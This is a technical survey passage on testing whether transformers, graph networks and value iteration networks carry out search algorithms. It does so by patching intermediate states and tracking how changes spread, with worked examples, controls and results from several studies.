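Ordinary breadth-first search with one expansion per network step moves the frontier forward one hop per step. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) constructs a two-layer transformer that works at this pace, solving reachability in D continuous reasoning steps, where D is the graph's diameter (the largest distance between two connected nodes). Trained models can show the same pace on chains. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a looped transformer's attention moves forward one token per pass.

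A network may fit several expansions into one pass, advancing the frontier by a fixed number of hops, v, each time. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* relates v to the length of the training problems divided by the number of passes allowed in training. For example, if problems have 24 positions and the model gets eight passes, it must cover three positions per pass.

A faster pace also changes what a probe can find. If the frontier advances three hops per pass along the path S–A–B–C–D–E, it moves from S to C in one pass, and a probe applied between passes never finds A or B in the frontier. A cumulative set of reached nodes would gain A, B and C at once.

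In **path merging**, every node stores a set of nodes it can reach, and at each step it adds those nodes' sets to its own. If node 1 can reach 3, and 3 can reach 5, one merge adds 5 to node 1's set. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) construct a transformer in which each added layer doubles the range of these sets. The model runs a depth-first search, which follows one branch and backtracks at dead ends. Before every move, a model with k layers can check for the target up to 1 + 2^(k−3) hops ahead, which is nine hops for six layers and 17 for seven.

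The range of the stored sets grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops, but a patched change spreads by a slightly different rule. If each set has range r when the experimenter changes the set at u, the next merge carries the change to nodes up to r hops away, because only those nodes have u in their sets. The sets now have range 2r, so the following merge carries the change another 2r hops, for a total of 3r. After n merges, the change has spread up to r × (2^n − 1) hops.

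A later patch therefore spreads faster under path merging, but timing doesn't affect how fast a patch spreads under an algorithm with a fixed speed. Patching the same network at two different steps distinguishes the two algorithms better than a single patch, because the result of a single patch might fit both.

The numbers for path merging are upper limits. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), trained models often merged smaller sets than the largest available. Changes can also spread in the opposite direction, along the edges, if a network stores at each node the set of nodes that can reach it.

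A change may also skip positions. In what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, each position merges with only one earlier position per layer, at a distance of 1, then 2, then 4, and so on. If the experimenter patches one position after layer 2, the change appears 4, 8 and 12 positions later after two more layers, but nowhere in between. A change that spread steadily from each position to the next would count against this algorithm.

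Li and colleagues also describe a test in the opposite direction. They change the first reshuffling in the list, then restore the original activations at all positions up to some point and check whether the final answer recovers. With 16 reshufflings, recovery under the associative algorithm requires restoring the first 2 positions after layer 1, the first 4 after layer 2, the first 8 after layer 3 and all 16 after layer 4. Under an algorithm that moves one position per layer, it requires restoring only the first 2, 3, 4 and 5 positions at the same layers.

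A network can also search by backward chaining, starting at the goal and following edges in reverse. The label formula still holds if distances count edges toward the goal, so a node added to the backward frontier affects only nodes that can reach it. On the one-way path from S to E, patching C into the frontier should produce D next in a forward search and B next in a backward search. On an undirected path, either search could move from C to B or D.

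Backward search is especially simple in a tree because each node has only one parent, so the search follows a single chain even where a forward search would branch. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-layer model that traces the path from the goal toward the root by one edge per layer, for at most five edges. For longer paths, the model traces back from several nodes at once, stores the partial paths at different token positions and joins them near the end. Joining two three-edge paths end to end extends the reach from three edges to six in one step. A single late jump in reach is therefore compatible with backward chaining at one edge per layer up to that point.

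When a question names two candidate goals, a backward search can start from both. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* represents this search as one combined set of nodes, without recording which candidate led to which node. The set can show that the search has reached the root, but not which candidate it reached the root from. A network that answers by backward search needs to distinguish the two searches in some way, and a probe for the combined set would miss that distinction.

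In bidirectional search, one search runs forward from the start and another runs backward from the goal until they meet. If each advances one hop per step, together they cover 2, 4, 6 and 8 edges of the path after one, two, three and four steps, but a change in either frontier still moves only one hop per step.

On the path from S to E, the forward frontier after one step is {A} and the backward frontier is {D}. A probe that doesn't distinguish between them would detect {A, D}, the same result as adding D to a forward search, so the experimenter has to check the unpatched run first. Patching D into the forward frontier at this point also makes the two searches meet immediately, so the network could signal that it has found a route before the change has spread to any other node.

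## Designing the test and ruling out trivial spread

Testing these predictions requires a readout of the search state, a mapping from network steps to algorithm steps, and pairs of runs that differ only in the state under test. The experiment must also rule out spread caused by the architecture alone, because a disturbance in a convolutional or graph network can move outward step by step even if the network has never learned to search.

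### Reading the state and matching the steps

The experimenter first fits the readouts on unpatched runs only. A probe trained on patched runs could learn to recognize a patch and output the predicted state even if the network never computed it. The test runs should also come from different mazes or graphs than the fitting runs. Sesodia and colleagues ask five questions about each cycle, so they split their 5,000 prompts by cycle rather than by question, which keeps any cycle from appearing in both the 4,000 fitting prompts and the 1,000 test prompts.

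In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) study a looped transformer that follows chains of relations between 200 entities. The prompt names the starting entity and the relations, and the model has to recall each link from its weights. They fit a separate probe for each pass, hop and token position, then freeze the probes. They count the correct entity as decoded only if the probe ranks it first with a probability of roughly 0.9 or more.

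The timetable also comes from unpatched runs. For each algorithm step, the experimenter records the first network step at which the matching state appears in the readout. In Massoli and colleagues' model, the probes had typically decoded the first 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8 hops of a ten-hop chain at the start of passes 1 to 5. An experimenter who assumed one hop per pass would expect only the first 4 hops at the start of pass 5 and would score correct propagation as an error.

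Even a network that executes an algorithm exactly may need several steps for each step of the algorithm. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a graph network that can learn exact breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, provided that no node has too many neighbours. This network can need the extra steps because it works on individual bits.

Representational similarity analysis, used in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, can also find the timetable without a probe. It tests whether pairs of problems with similar frontiers also have similar activations. Repeating the comparison for every combination of network step and search depth shows which depth each step resembles most. A score called diagonality then measures whether deeper frontiers match later steps, without assuming one hop per step. This method can show how fast the search proceeds,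 but it can't identify the nodes in the frontier, so the comparison after a patch still needs a decoder.

The experimenter should settle the timetable before looking at any patched run. A timetable adjusted afterwards could explain away almost any delay.

### Choosing the runs and making the patch

Base and donor should be equally far along in their searches. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, a looped transformer follows a list of relations. Replacing the next relation's state with the same token's state from a later pass made the model skip that relation. A donor from the wrong pass can therefore change the model's progress through the search as well as its current node.

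Massoli and colleagues pair two runs only if the probes have decoded both up to the same hop, the remaining relations are identical, and the runs differ in both their current entity and their final answer. This strict matching excludes some runs. At the second pass, 97% of test questions had reached the selected hop, but only 51% had at the fourth, so a score for the fourth pass describes only about half of the model's runs.

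The donor also shouldn't let the model reach a different answer through a shortcut. Two of the models in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* chose between candidate answers partly by counting each one's incoming edges. The donors in its patching experiments come from a graph in which two edges have swapped destinations, so every node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing edges.

Miller and colleagues, in their study of faithfulness metrics, list six choices that define a patch:

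- the size of the parts to replace, such as attention heads or single neurons
- whether to change a part's output everywhere or only along one connection
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether the patch removes or restores the original information
- whether to patch the suspected mechanism or everything outside it

All seven earlier studies in the survey differed from one another in at least one of these respects. Replacing activations with zeros or random noise is especially risky because it can push the network far outside its usual range.

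A patch can also replace only part of a vector. Massoli and colleagues compute

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

where h is the base run's vector at one token and P keeps only the directions that the probe uses to tell entities apart. These span 199 of 768 dimensions. Replacing the whole vector would bring along everything else that differs between the runs. But if later steps read the entity from directions that the probe ignores, the partial patch fails even though the network uses the state, so it makes sense to run both versions.

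After the patch, the experimenter uses the frozen readouts to decode every location at every remaining step, including locations where the algorithm predicts no change. The first reading, taken immediately after the patch, shows whether the intended state is in place. The experimenter compares these readings with the algorithm run forward from the same edit.

### Scoring by distance and step

A single accuracy figure for the whole run can be very high even when the patch has had almost no effect. Suppose one-way edges connect nodes 1 to 20 in a line, and the experimenter adds node 10 to the frontier of a breadth-first search when it contains node 2. Over the next six steps, the frontier should be {3, 11}, {4, 12} and so on up to {8, 16}. Suppose the network loses the new branch after node 12.

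| Steps after the patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all 20 nodes | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Agreement at the new wavefront | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

The average over all nodes is 96.7%, but it would be 95% even if the patch had no effect, because most nodes are outside the frontier in every version of the search.

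A better score keeps distance and time apart. For each distance d from the patch, counted in moves or edges, and each number of steps n after it, the experimenter can report two rates:

- **Hit rate H(d, n):** among locations where the edit changes the algorithm's state, the share where the decoded state matches the edited algorithm
- **False-change rate F(d, n):** among locations where the edit changes nothing in the algorithm, the share where the decoded state differs from the base run anyway

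If the wavefront stalls, the hit rate drops to zero beyond some distance. A disturbance that spreads everywhere may have a high hit rate, but it also has a high false-change rate.

For a value map, the size of the change matters as well. If A is the change that the algorithm predicts at a location and N is the decoded change, a suitable score is

G(d, n) = sum of (N × A) / sum of A²

with both sums over all locations at distance d after n steps. G is 1 if changes have the right size on average, 0.5 if they are half as large as predicted, and 0 if the network doesn't respond. Where A is zero everywhere, the false-change rate takes over.

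Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) faced the same problem without patching in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*. They trained graph networks to imitate breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, and pointed out that accuracy at the last step doesn't show whether a network followed the algorithm. Average accuracy over all steps can also mislead, because a network can raise it by continuing to run after the search is over. They therefore also plotted accuracy at each step. If a network immediately marks every node as reachable, its accuracy starts low and rises steadily as the real search reaches more nodes.

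In one of their comparisons, a network trained only on final answers for 20-node graphs predicted the correct predecessor of a node (the one before it on the shortest path) in 95.6% of cases at the last step. However, its agreement with Bellman-Ford averaged only 79.0% across all steps. A version also trained on intermediate steps scored about 97% on both measures.

### Spread that the architecture forces

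A convolution with a 3×3 kernel computes each cell's new activation from that cell and its eight neighbours. A change in one cell can therefore affect only the surrounding 3×3 block after one layer, the 5×5 block after two, and the (2n + 1)×(2n + 1) block after n. This limit follows from the architecture, so it holds for random weights too.

For example, a network might only blur, replacing each cell's value in a corridor with half that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A change of 1 in one cell becomes 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 after one step and 0.06, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25, 0.06 after two. The change spreads one cell per step and weakens with distance, much as a discounted value would, even though the network does no goal-directed computation.

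Message passing has the same effect on a graph. In each round, every node updates its state from its direct neighbours, so a change travels at most one edge per round, the same speed as breadth-first search. In either kind of network, search predicts that a change will reach distance d after d steps, but the architecture allows any disturbance to do the same. The evidence therefore has to come from places the disturbance could have reached but didn't, and from the size of the change where it did arrive.

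The limit is looser if one network step contains several layers. Three 3×3 layers let a change spread up to three cells per step. In the DRC agents that play Sokoban, a summary of the whole board can carry a change across the grid within one tick.

Attention imposes no such limit, since within a single layer a token can read from any token available to it. If a change in a transformer still advances hop by hop, training must have produced that pace. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* supports this with a task that ordinary transformers learned to solve by combining many positions in parallel. Looped transformers learned to work through the positions in order, even though their attention could reach every position.

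In most language models, each token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. If a prompt lists a chain's links in order, a change can therefore only move forward along the chain, whatever the model has learned. Sesodia and colleagues shuffle the links so that the order of the chain no longer matches the order of the text.

### Walls, one-way moves and detours

In a maze, the simplest way to separate search from mere locality is to patch a cell that is close to another one in space but far away on foot. In this small maze, # marks a wall and C connects the two rows:

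```
T1  T2  T3  T4
#   #   #   C
B1  B2  B3  B4
```

T1 and B1 are two cells apart with a wall between them. Two 3×3 layers can carry a disturbance through the wall, but an agent needs eight moves to go around it. If the experimenter patches a high value into T1 or adds T1 to a frontier, the algorithm predicts no change in B1 before step 8. A change at step 2 means that the disturbance has spread through the wall.

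A second maze without the wall between T1 and B1 makes the comparison cleaner. In that maze, the same patch should affect B1 at step 2. The wiring allows the same spread in both mazes, so the difference between the two responses measures how much the wall matters to the network. The experimenter should also run an untrained network on both mazes. Its responses may differ somewhat too, because the wall is part of its input.

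A network can leak and still be planning. Nardelli and colleagues' planners could represent a wall as a closed gate or as a penalty, and the two respond differently to large patches. Suppose the goal is just beyond T1, with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. T1 then has a value of 1 and B1 has a value of 0.43. Suppose also that the network applies a penalty of 1 for entering a wall cell.

If the experimenter sets T1 to 2, the wall cell below it rises to 1.8 after one backup, and B1 rises to 0.62 (0.9 × 1.8 − 1) after two. The change crosses the wall because the patched value is large enough to outweigh the penalty. If the experimenter sets T1 to 1.5, the route through the wall would give B1 only 0.22, so B1 keeps its old value until the change arrives along the corridor. With these numbers, a change crosses the wall only if the patched value exceeds about 1.77, whereas a closed gate would block a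 value of any size. Repeating the wall test with several patch sizes therefore shows whether the network has learned to treat walls as penalties or as closed gates.

One-way moves provide a second contrast. A disturbance in a convolution can pass through a one-way door in both directions. A value change should pass only against the direction of travel and a frontier change only with it, so the door can also help distinguish the two algorithms. An open room gives a small contrast if agents can move only up, down, left and right, because a diagonal neighbour is one layer away for a 3×3 convolution but two moves away for the algorithm.

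These contrasts are much weaker in graph networks, because messages already follow the graph's edges and a missing edge blocks any change, including noise. The informative nodes are those that a change could reach but that the algorithm would leave alone. Adding an already visited node to the frontier should not change its neighbours, and lowering one node's distance should not change nodes that have a shorter route elsewhere. Nothing in an untrained message-passing network would keep either group from changing.

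### What each control rules out

| Control | Rival explanation | Prediction if the network runs the search |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal rank and norm | Any disturbance of this size would redirect the network | Much weaker redirection |
| Donor with the same search state but a different history | The patch carries the route taken so far | No change |
| Untrained network | Architecture and readout produce the match | Spread without the predicted pattern |
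| Donor with different edges ahead | The patch carries a finished answer | The search continues along the base run's edges |

For the random control, Massoli and colleagues project the difference between donor and base onto 199 random directions instead of the 199 that identify entities, then scale the result to the length of the original patch. The control therefore matches the original patch in both size and number of dimensions.

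This control should have some effect, because a random selection of 199 out of 768 dimensions keeps about a quarter of the squared length of the donor's difference. The random patch therefore still points partly toward the donor, and at the first pass it produced the donor's answer in 51% of cases. The evidence is the gap between the two patches' results.

Random directions can also be too weak a control. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković, 2023) reports results for a graph network trained on Bellman-Ford. Noise along random directions lowered its accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.2%, while noise along directions in which the activations differed between related graphs lowered it to 88.6%. The network's states had 128 dimensions, but three accounted for 96% of the variation across graphs and steps, so a random direction mostly changes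 the state in ways that it normally varies little. Drawing the control directions from those in which activations do vary would make the test harder.

A donor with the same search state but a different history tests whether the patch transfers anything besides that state. In Massoli and colleagues' version, the donor reaches the same entity through other relations and has the same relations still to follow. The patch should leave the answer unchanged, and it did in more than 98% of cases. A changed answer would have meant that later steps were using some trace of the earlier route. For breadth-first search, the donor needs the same visited set as well as the same frontier.

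The experimenter should repeat the entire procedure, including fitting the probes, on an untrained network with the same wiring but random weights, because a flexible probe may find the search state in activations that merely mix the input. If a patch doesn't spread in the untrained network, that is only limited evidence that its spread in the trained network is nontrivial, since random weights can make any disturbance die out quickly. A fairer comparison would be a network of the same design trained on the same mazes for another task, such as counting open cells.

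Donors with different edges can show whether the network recomputes the rest of the route or the patch carries a finished answer, but only if the edges differ at a depth the search has not yet reached. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, the base and donor differ in two edges at one depth, which swap the ends of two chains. Both runs have the same frontier until the search reaches that depth. A patch made before then should leave the base answer unchanged if the network recomputes the rest of the route, and change it if the patch carries a finished answer.

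Once the search has passed the exchanged edges, the donor's current node lies on the other chain. All later edges are the same in both graphs, so this patch can no longer distinguish recomputing from carrying, because both give the same answer. The donor's graph would need a second difference, ahead of its current node, so that continuing along the base run's edges leads to a different node.

### Value iteration networks as a calibration

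A negative result may mean that the network doesn't search, or that the readout, timetable or score is wrong. Running the test on a network whose algorithm is largely known helps to distinguish these possibilities.

In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built such a network for grid mazes. One part turns an image of the maze into a map of rewards. The rest combines a convolution with a maximum over actions, like Nardelli and colleagues' later planners. The kernel is 3×3, and the network repeats this update K times with the same weights. In one set of experiments, K was 10 for 8×8 mazes and 20 for 16×16 mazes.

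By design, the value map is its own layer and needs no probe, each repetition is one sweep, and a change moves at most one cell per repetition, so experimenters do not have to establish these facts themselves. The update also has no separate term that keeps a cell's old value. A single-step patch should therefore disappear from its own cell after one repetition, unless training has given an action some weight on the cell itself, which works like a stay-put action.

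In the main maze experiments, the networks learned from demonstrations of good moves, so any value map that led to the right moves would satisfy the training objective. The kernel weights stand for discounted transition probabilities, but they aren't constrained to add up to less than 1, so a patched value could grow from cell to cell instead of fading.

A value iteration network applies the same kernel in every cell, so the kernel can't block propagation at walls. Tamar and colleagues found that their networks instead learned strongly negative rewards for obstacles, and 97% of the planned routes in 28×28 mazes reached the goal without a collision. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) criticises the assumption that every action is available in every cell. In a wall test, a large patch may therefore pass through the wall.

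Later designs build in more of the Bellman backup. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021) computes separate transition probabilities for each state, as the Bellman equation requires. Nardelli and colleagues give each cell a gate p between 0 and 1. In the stricter of their two designs, a cell with reward r updates to

new v = max(old v, r + p × (v′ − r))

where v′ is the highest value among its neighbours. If p is 0, the second term is just r, and no value can pass through the cell. Where r is 0, each cell multiplies the incoming value by its own p, so a raised value should shrink by the product of the gates along its route. The old v in the formula means that the raised value also stays behind in every cell it has passed.

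An experimenter can predict the exact effect of a patch from the trained kernels, rewards and gates, then compare the network's response with both that prediction and the one from textbook value iteration. The first prediction uses the network's own update rule, so a mismatch with it means the procedure contains an error. If only the textbook prediction fails, training has distorted the algorithm.

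### Graph networks trained on every step

Veličković and colleagues' networks play the same role for graph searches. After each round, the network had to output the algorithm's state at that step: whether each node had been reached, its current distance from the start, and its predecessor. The training target therefore matches each round to one step of the algorithm, and message passing lets a change travel at most one edge per round.

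Their version of breadth-first search stores the set of all nodes reached so far, so a node that a patch deletes should return at the next step if one of its neighbours is still in the set.

The best of these networks was trained on graphs of 20 nodes. On graphs of 100 nodes, it matched the algorithm on reachability in 99.9% of cases across all steps, and on predecessors in 90.9%. On graphs of 1,500 nodes, its accuracy on predecessors fell to 74.9%. Calibration is therefore best done on small graphs, where the unpatched network is close to the real algorithm.

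Even a network supervised on every step may respond wrongly to a patch, because its training doesn't include states edited midway. The network may also hold the state in two places, since it keeps a hidden vector for each node and can receive its previous outputs as inputs. If a patch changes the distance only in the returned output, the hidden vector may still contain the old distance, and the network may restore it.

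The Bellman-Ford network that Mirjanić and colleagues studied often chose incorrectly between two routes of similar length. They suspect that the maximum operation causes this, because during training it passes corrections only to the largest input, even when another is almost as large. A small patch may therefore fail to change a predecessor because the network can't distinguish the two lengths, even though it would respond correctly to a larger patch.

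The network also failed on distances longer than those common in training. When Mirjanić and colleagues made the test graphs sparser, the average distance between nodes rose from 0.15 to 1.1 and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Scaling down the edge weights restored accuracy. Every prediction was wrong for nodes to which the network assigned a distance above 1.5. Patching in such a distance would test how the network handles unfamiliar numbers more than how it propagates them.

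Nearly all of the network's wrong final predictions had been right at an earlier step, whereas Bellman-Ford never replaces a correct result with a wrong one. A correctly propagated change could be lost in the same way. Comparing each location with the same location in the unpatched run shows whether it would have lost its correct state without the patch.

Mirjanić and colleagues also compared the network with deliberately faulty versions of Bellman-Ford. One shrinks distances by a constant factor, another adds noise, and a third chooses predecessors by the weight of a single edge instead of the full distance. On ordinary inputs, the network matched the correct algorithm most closely, though it was also close to the shrinking and noisy versions. Patching could further separate some of these versions. For example, a network that used only single edge weights would choose the same predecessors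 whatever distance an experimenter patched in.

Their method for generating related graphs could supply the donors. It assigns each node u an arbitrary number h(u) and adds h(u) − h(v) to the weight of every edge from u to v. Bellman-Ford then makes the same choices at every step, but the distance to u changes by h(s) − h(u), where s is the start. An experimenter could use donors from these graphs, gradually increase the difference in distance, and record when the patched network switches to another route. Exact Bellman-Ford switches as soon as the other route is shorter, so any delay measures the network's loss of resolution.

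## Patches on chains of steps in looped transformers

Every step on a chain has exactly one correct state, which a short program can compute. In 2026 several research groups patched looped transformers midway through tasks of this kind and checked the states that followed. In the simplest experiments, they inserted an unrelated state and recorded which later results went wrong. In others, they took the replacement from a second walk, so the algorithm predicted exactly what the later results should change to.

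### Damage that follows the frontier

The models in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* process lists of reorderings, similar to those in Li and colleagues' task. Each item might be one of the 24 reorderings of four objects. At every position, the model must output the combined effect of all reorderings so far, so each answer follows from the previous answer and the current item.

Zhang and colleagues read the model's answers after each pass through its looped block. The correct answers formed an unbroken stretch from the start of the list, the solved prefix, and each pass extended it by a nearly constant number of positions, v. The end of this prefix is the frontier. Its speed depended on how many passes the model had in training for a list of n items. For reorderings of four objects, the median speeds were:

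| Passes in training | Positions required per pass | Measured v |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 models, v was almost exactly proportional to the required speed, but this rule has limits. With a set of 60 reorderings of five objects, models reached only about 2.5 positions per pass when training required four. Models that tracked parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even) never went slower than 1 to 1.5 positions per pass, however many passes they had.

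A moving frontier also explains which answers a model gets wrong when it has too few passes. One group of models was trained with eight passes on lists of 32 reorderings. They answered 69% of positions correctly after eight passes and 97% after 16. The late positions had been wrong because the frontier had not reached them yet. With many more passes, however, accuracy fell, to 78% after 48.

Zhang and colleagues summarize the timing with a quantity called convergence time:

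τ(n, i) = the first pass after which the output at position i of a list of length n no longer changes

They measure it only on lists the model solves, then check how the largest τ in a list grows with n. If a model uses a shortcut that takes the same number of passes for any length, τ stays constant. If it merges ever larger groups of positions in parallel, τ grows with the logarithm of n. If it works through the list in order, τ grows in proportion to n, by 1/v passes per added position.

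To check the measure, the researchers trained parity models in a streaming setup that forces serial work. Each item becomes visible one pass after the previous one, so no model can finish early. The measured slope was 1.00 passes per position, as expected. The opposite check was less clean. Parity models with a fixed number of passes can't keep slowing down as lists get longer, but they still showed slopes of about 0.4 over the short range of lengths they could solve.

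### Why measurements after convergence say little

Several common tests of looped models examine late passes, for example by skipping one and checking whether the answer survives, or by comparing the computations in successive passes. Zhang and colleagues prove that such tests can't identify the algorithm once the model has settled. If G is one pass and h is the settled state, then G(h) = h. Skipping further passes therefore leaves h unchanged, and all further passes look identical because they start from the same state. This holds however the model reached h. A model that stepped through the list in ten passes and then stayed at h for six looks the same in those last six passes as a model that found the answer at once.

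They also trained 64 models that solved every list of the lengths used in training. On longer lists, their success ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 50 models with enough solved examples for the test, skipping a pass never changed a correct answer, and no measure of similarity between passes was clearly related to success on longer lists.

A patch has to come early, because once the frontier has moved well beyond a position, later answers no longer depend on that position's state. A patch there can then show only whether the patched state persists.

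### Damage cones

Zhang and colleagues tested whether later answers depend on the frontier by replacing the state at one position after one pass with an unrelated state, then running the remaining passes. If a model advances one position per pass, replacing the state at position 8 right after pass 8 should spoil the answers from position 9 onward, because the model still has to compute them from position 8. The same replacement after pass 20 should not change the answers at positions 9 to 20, because the model has already computed them.

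Both models they tested fit this picture. Damage earlier in the list did not affect positions the frontier had already passed, but it caused errors at positions the frontier had not yet reached. The boundary between the two moved at the same speed v measured from the readouts. The slope of the damage cone thus gives a second estimate of the frontier's speed, based on interventions instead of decoded answers.

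Damage never travelled toward the start of the list in any of the 72 combinations of position and pass, but this is weak evidence because the architecture rules out backward damage in advance. The main models have no encoding of position, so they can tell the order of the items only if each position reads from earlier positions alone. The immunity behind the frontier and the speed at which damage spreads are more informative, since the architecture forces neither.

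Patching the block's components separately showed that nearly all the damage that spread from one position to another went through the attention in the first of the block's two layers. About ten times as much went through that layer's attention as through the second's.

In three of the four models compared, an answer overwritten behind the frontier stayed wrong in 95% to 99% of cases. In the fourth, which worked with the set of 60 reorderings, it stayed wrong in only 2% because the model restored the correct answer within about one pass. The first three models resemble Bellman-Ford, which keeps a stored distance until it finds a shorter one, while the fourth resembles value iteration, which recomputes every value. All four models advance a frontier, so whether a patched answer persists is a separate property from how fast the search advances.

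Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the whole solved prefix from one list into a run on another list. A persistent model kept 97% to 100% of the transplanted answers, while the self-repairing model restored 99% of its own answers. These scores cover only the transplanted positions, so they don't show whether the answers further down the list continued from the transplanted prefix.

A damage cone shows which positions depend on which, and until when, but not the rule that connects them. A model that added numbers along the list would produce the same cone as one that combined reorderings, because any serial computation goes wrong from the damaged step onward. To identify the rule, the experimenter has to patch in a meaningful state and predict the specific results that should follow.

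### Redirecting a walk around a cycle

Sesodia and colleagues did this in their cycle task. Before patching, they found where the nodes of the walk become readable and compared the looped model with the ordinary 32-layer transformer.

At the learning rate that suited the looped model, all five of its training runs learned the task, but none of the ordinary model's did. At a lower rate, four of the ordinary model's five runs also learned it, so we can compare two models that both solve the task. The table gives the first layer, out of 32, at which linear probes could decode each node of a four-hop walk, for three runs of each model at the lower rate.

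| Model and run | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

Each pass of the looped model has four layers, so its nodes appear roughly one pass apart, a pattern Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase. Neither model was trained with labels showing which nodes lie along the way. In the ordinary model, most nodes become readable only in the last eight layers, so layer 16 has no readable current node to replace.

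The staircase also changes with the number of passes. On eight-hop walks, a model with 16 passes took about one hop per pass in two of three training runs and finished by pass 12, while a model with only four passes made several hops in each. Probes also show the direction of the walk. A 12-hop walk around a ring of 16 nodes ends at the same place as a four-hop walk backward, but in the model tested, probes decoded all 12 forward nodes and found only weak traces of the three intermediate nodes on the backward route.

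One training run had no staircase. Hops 2 to 7 never became readable, though the model answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, matching the other runs. A patching experiment on that model would have no intermediate nodes to check.

Patches from donors with the same cycle but a different start redirected every six-hop answer in three of five training runs, and in two of those three they did so from the second pass on. In the fourth run, the share of redirected answers reached 97% after the second pass. The fifth run answered only 76% of questions correctly without a patch, and patches redirected between 46% and 70% of its answers. An untrained model produced neither the original answer nor the redirected one.

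The timing makes it less likely that the early patches simply delivered a finished answer. After two passes, the walk had usually made only its first hop, and on four-hop walks the answer first became readable between passes 4 and 8, so the later passes must have computed much of the walk. But donors with a different cycle mostly failed. In the one training run that sometimes continued along the base run's links, donors with the same cycle also did not take over fully until the sixth pass. A version of the model with 16 passes showed no such effect in any run.

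So the early state holds enough to determine the rest of the donor's walk, but in most runs it doesn't work with another cycle's links. This may be because the state identifies the next link by its place in the prompt instead of by the name of a node. In a prompt with a different list, the same place would hold an unrelated link.

Node numbers above 9 take two digits. When Sesodia and colleagues patched the state only at the position just before the answer, the first digit changed to the donor's, but the second did so in fewer than a tenth of cases. To change the second digit, they had to patch the position of the first digit too.

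### Redirecting a chain of stored facts

The prompt in the cycle task lists every link, but in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on chains whose links the model has to remember. A natural example is "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", which requires recalling first that John Lennon performed the song and then that Yoko Ono was his spouse.

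Ordinary transformers have difficulty with chains of steps because they store facts in specific layers. If a fact needed for the second hop is stored only in an early layer, the computation has already passed that layer by the time the first hop is done. A looped model runs the same layers on every pass, so it can still use the fact on a later pass. Kohli and colleagues tested this with facts that had never been part of a longer chain in training. An ordinary transformer never learned to combine them, while a looped model with two passes succeeded on a substantial share.

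Massoli and colleagues patched one of their released models, which runs a four-layer block six times. The model learned 2,000 artificial facts and trained on chains of up to 13 hops, and the training loss covered only the final entity. On ten-hop chains, they replaced the most recently decoded entity with one from a matched donor. In the main version, they made this replacement only along the directions that the probe uses to tell entities apart.

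They then decoded the entities further along the chain after a single additional pass. For patches at the start of passes 2, 3 and 4, the results were:

| Distance from the patched entity | Probe's top choice is the predicted entity | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 hops | 81.3–97.9% | 15.1–18.0 bits |
| 3 hops | 30.9–70.6% | 2.0–9.8 bits |
| 4 hops | essentially unaffected | essentially none |

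Each bit of gain doubles the probability the probe assigns to the predicted entity, so the gains at one and two hops are very large. Random patches of the same size produced gains of only 3.2 to 8.4 bits.

The effect of patching an entity spread two hops reliably and three hops some of the time, which fits the model's normal pace of two or three hops per pass. This agreement matters because attention doesn't impose that pace, and the patch could have affected only the next entity or the whole rest of the chain at once.

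After all six passes, the model gave the answer that the donor's entity implies in most cases:

| Patch at the start of pass | Last decoded hop | Entity directions | Whole vector | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 79.1% | 84.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 8 | 88.4% | 92.4% | 20.8% |

The random control does best at the first pass. The model has not computed anything before that pass, so the patched state is just the stored vector for the starting entity, and patching it amounts to editing the prompt.

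Geometry can account for the figure of one half. The difference between two entities' stored vectors lies entirely within the entity directions, which is also why the first two patches give identical results in that row. The random patch is as long as this difference, but only about half of its length points toward the donor, because √(199/768) is 0.51. The result is almost equally far from both vectors. If the model treats it as whichever entity is closer, we would expect a rate near 50%. Massoli and colleagues leave this pass out of their comparison with the control. At passes 2 to 5, the entity patch beats the random one by 67.5 to 81.6 percentage points.

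In the control with the same entity but a different history, the answer stayed the same in at least 99.57% of cases when the patch covered the entity directions, and in at least 98.33% when it replaced the whole vector.

As in the cycle task, the predicted answer is also the donor's own, so the redirected answers alone don't rule out that the patch carried over a finished answer. The intermediate results help to rule this out. After patches at passes 1 to 4, the model gave the predicted answer in at most 0.4% of cases before pass 5, and in 77.3% to 97.9% of cases at pass 5. The nearer entities had already changed one pass after the patch. A finished answer carried along in the state would not produce this order.

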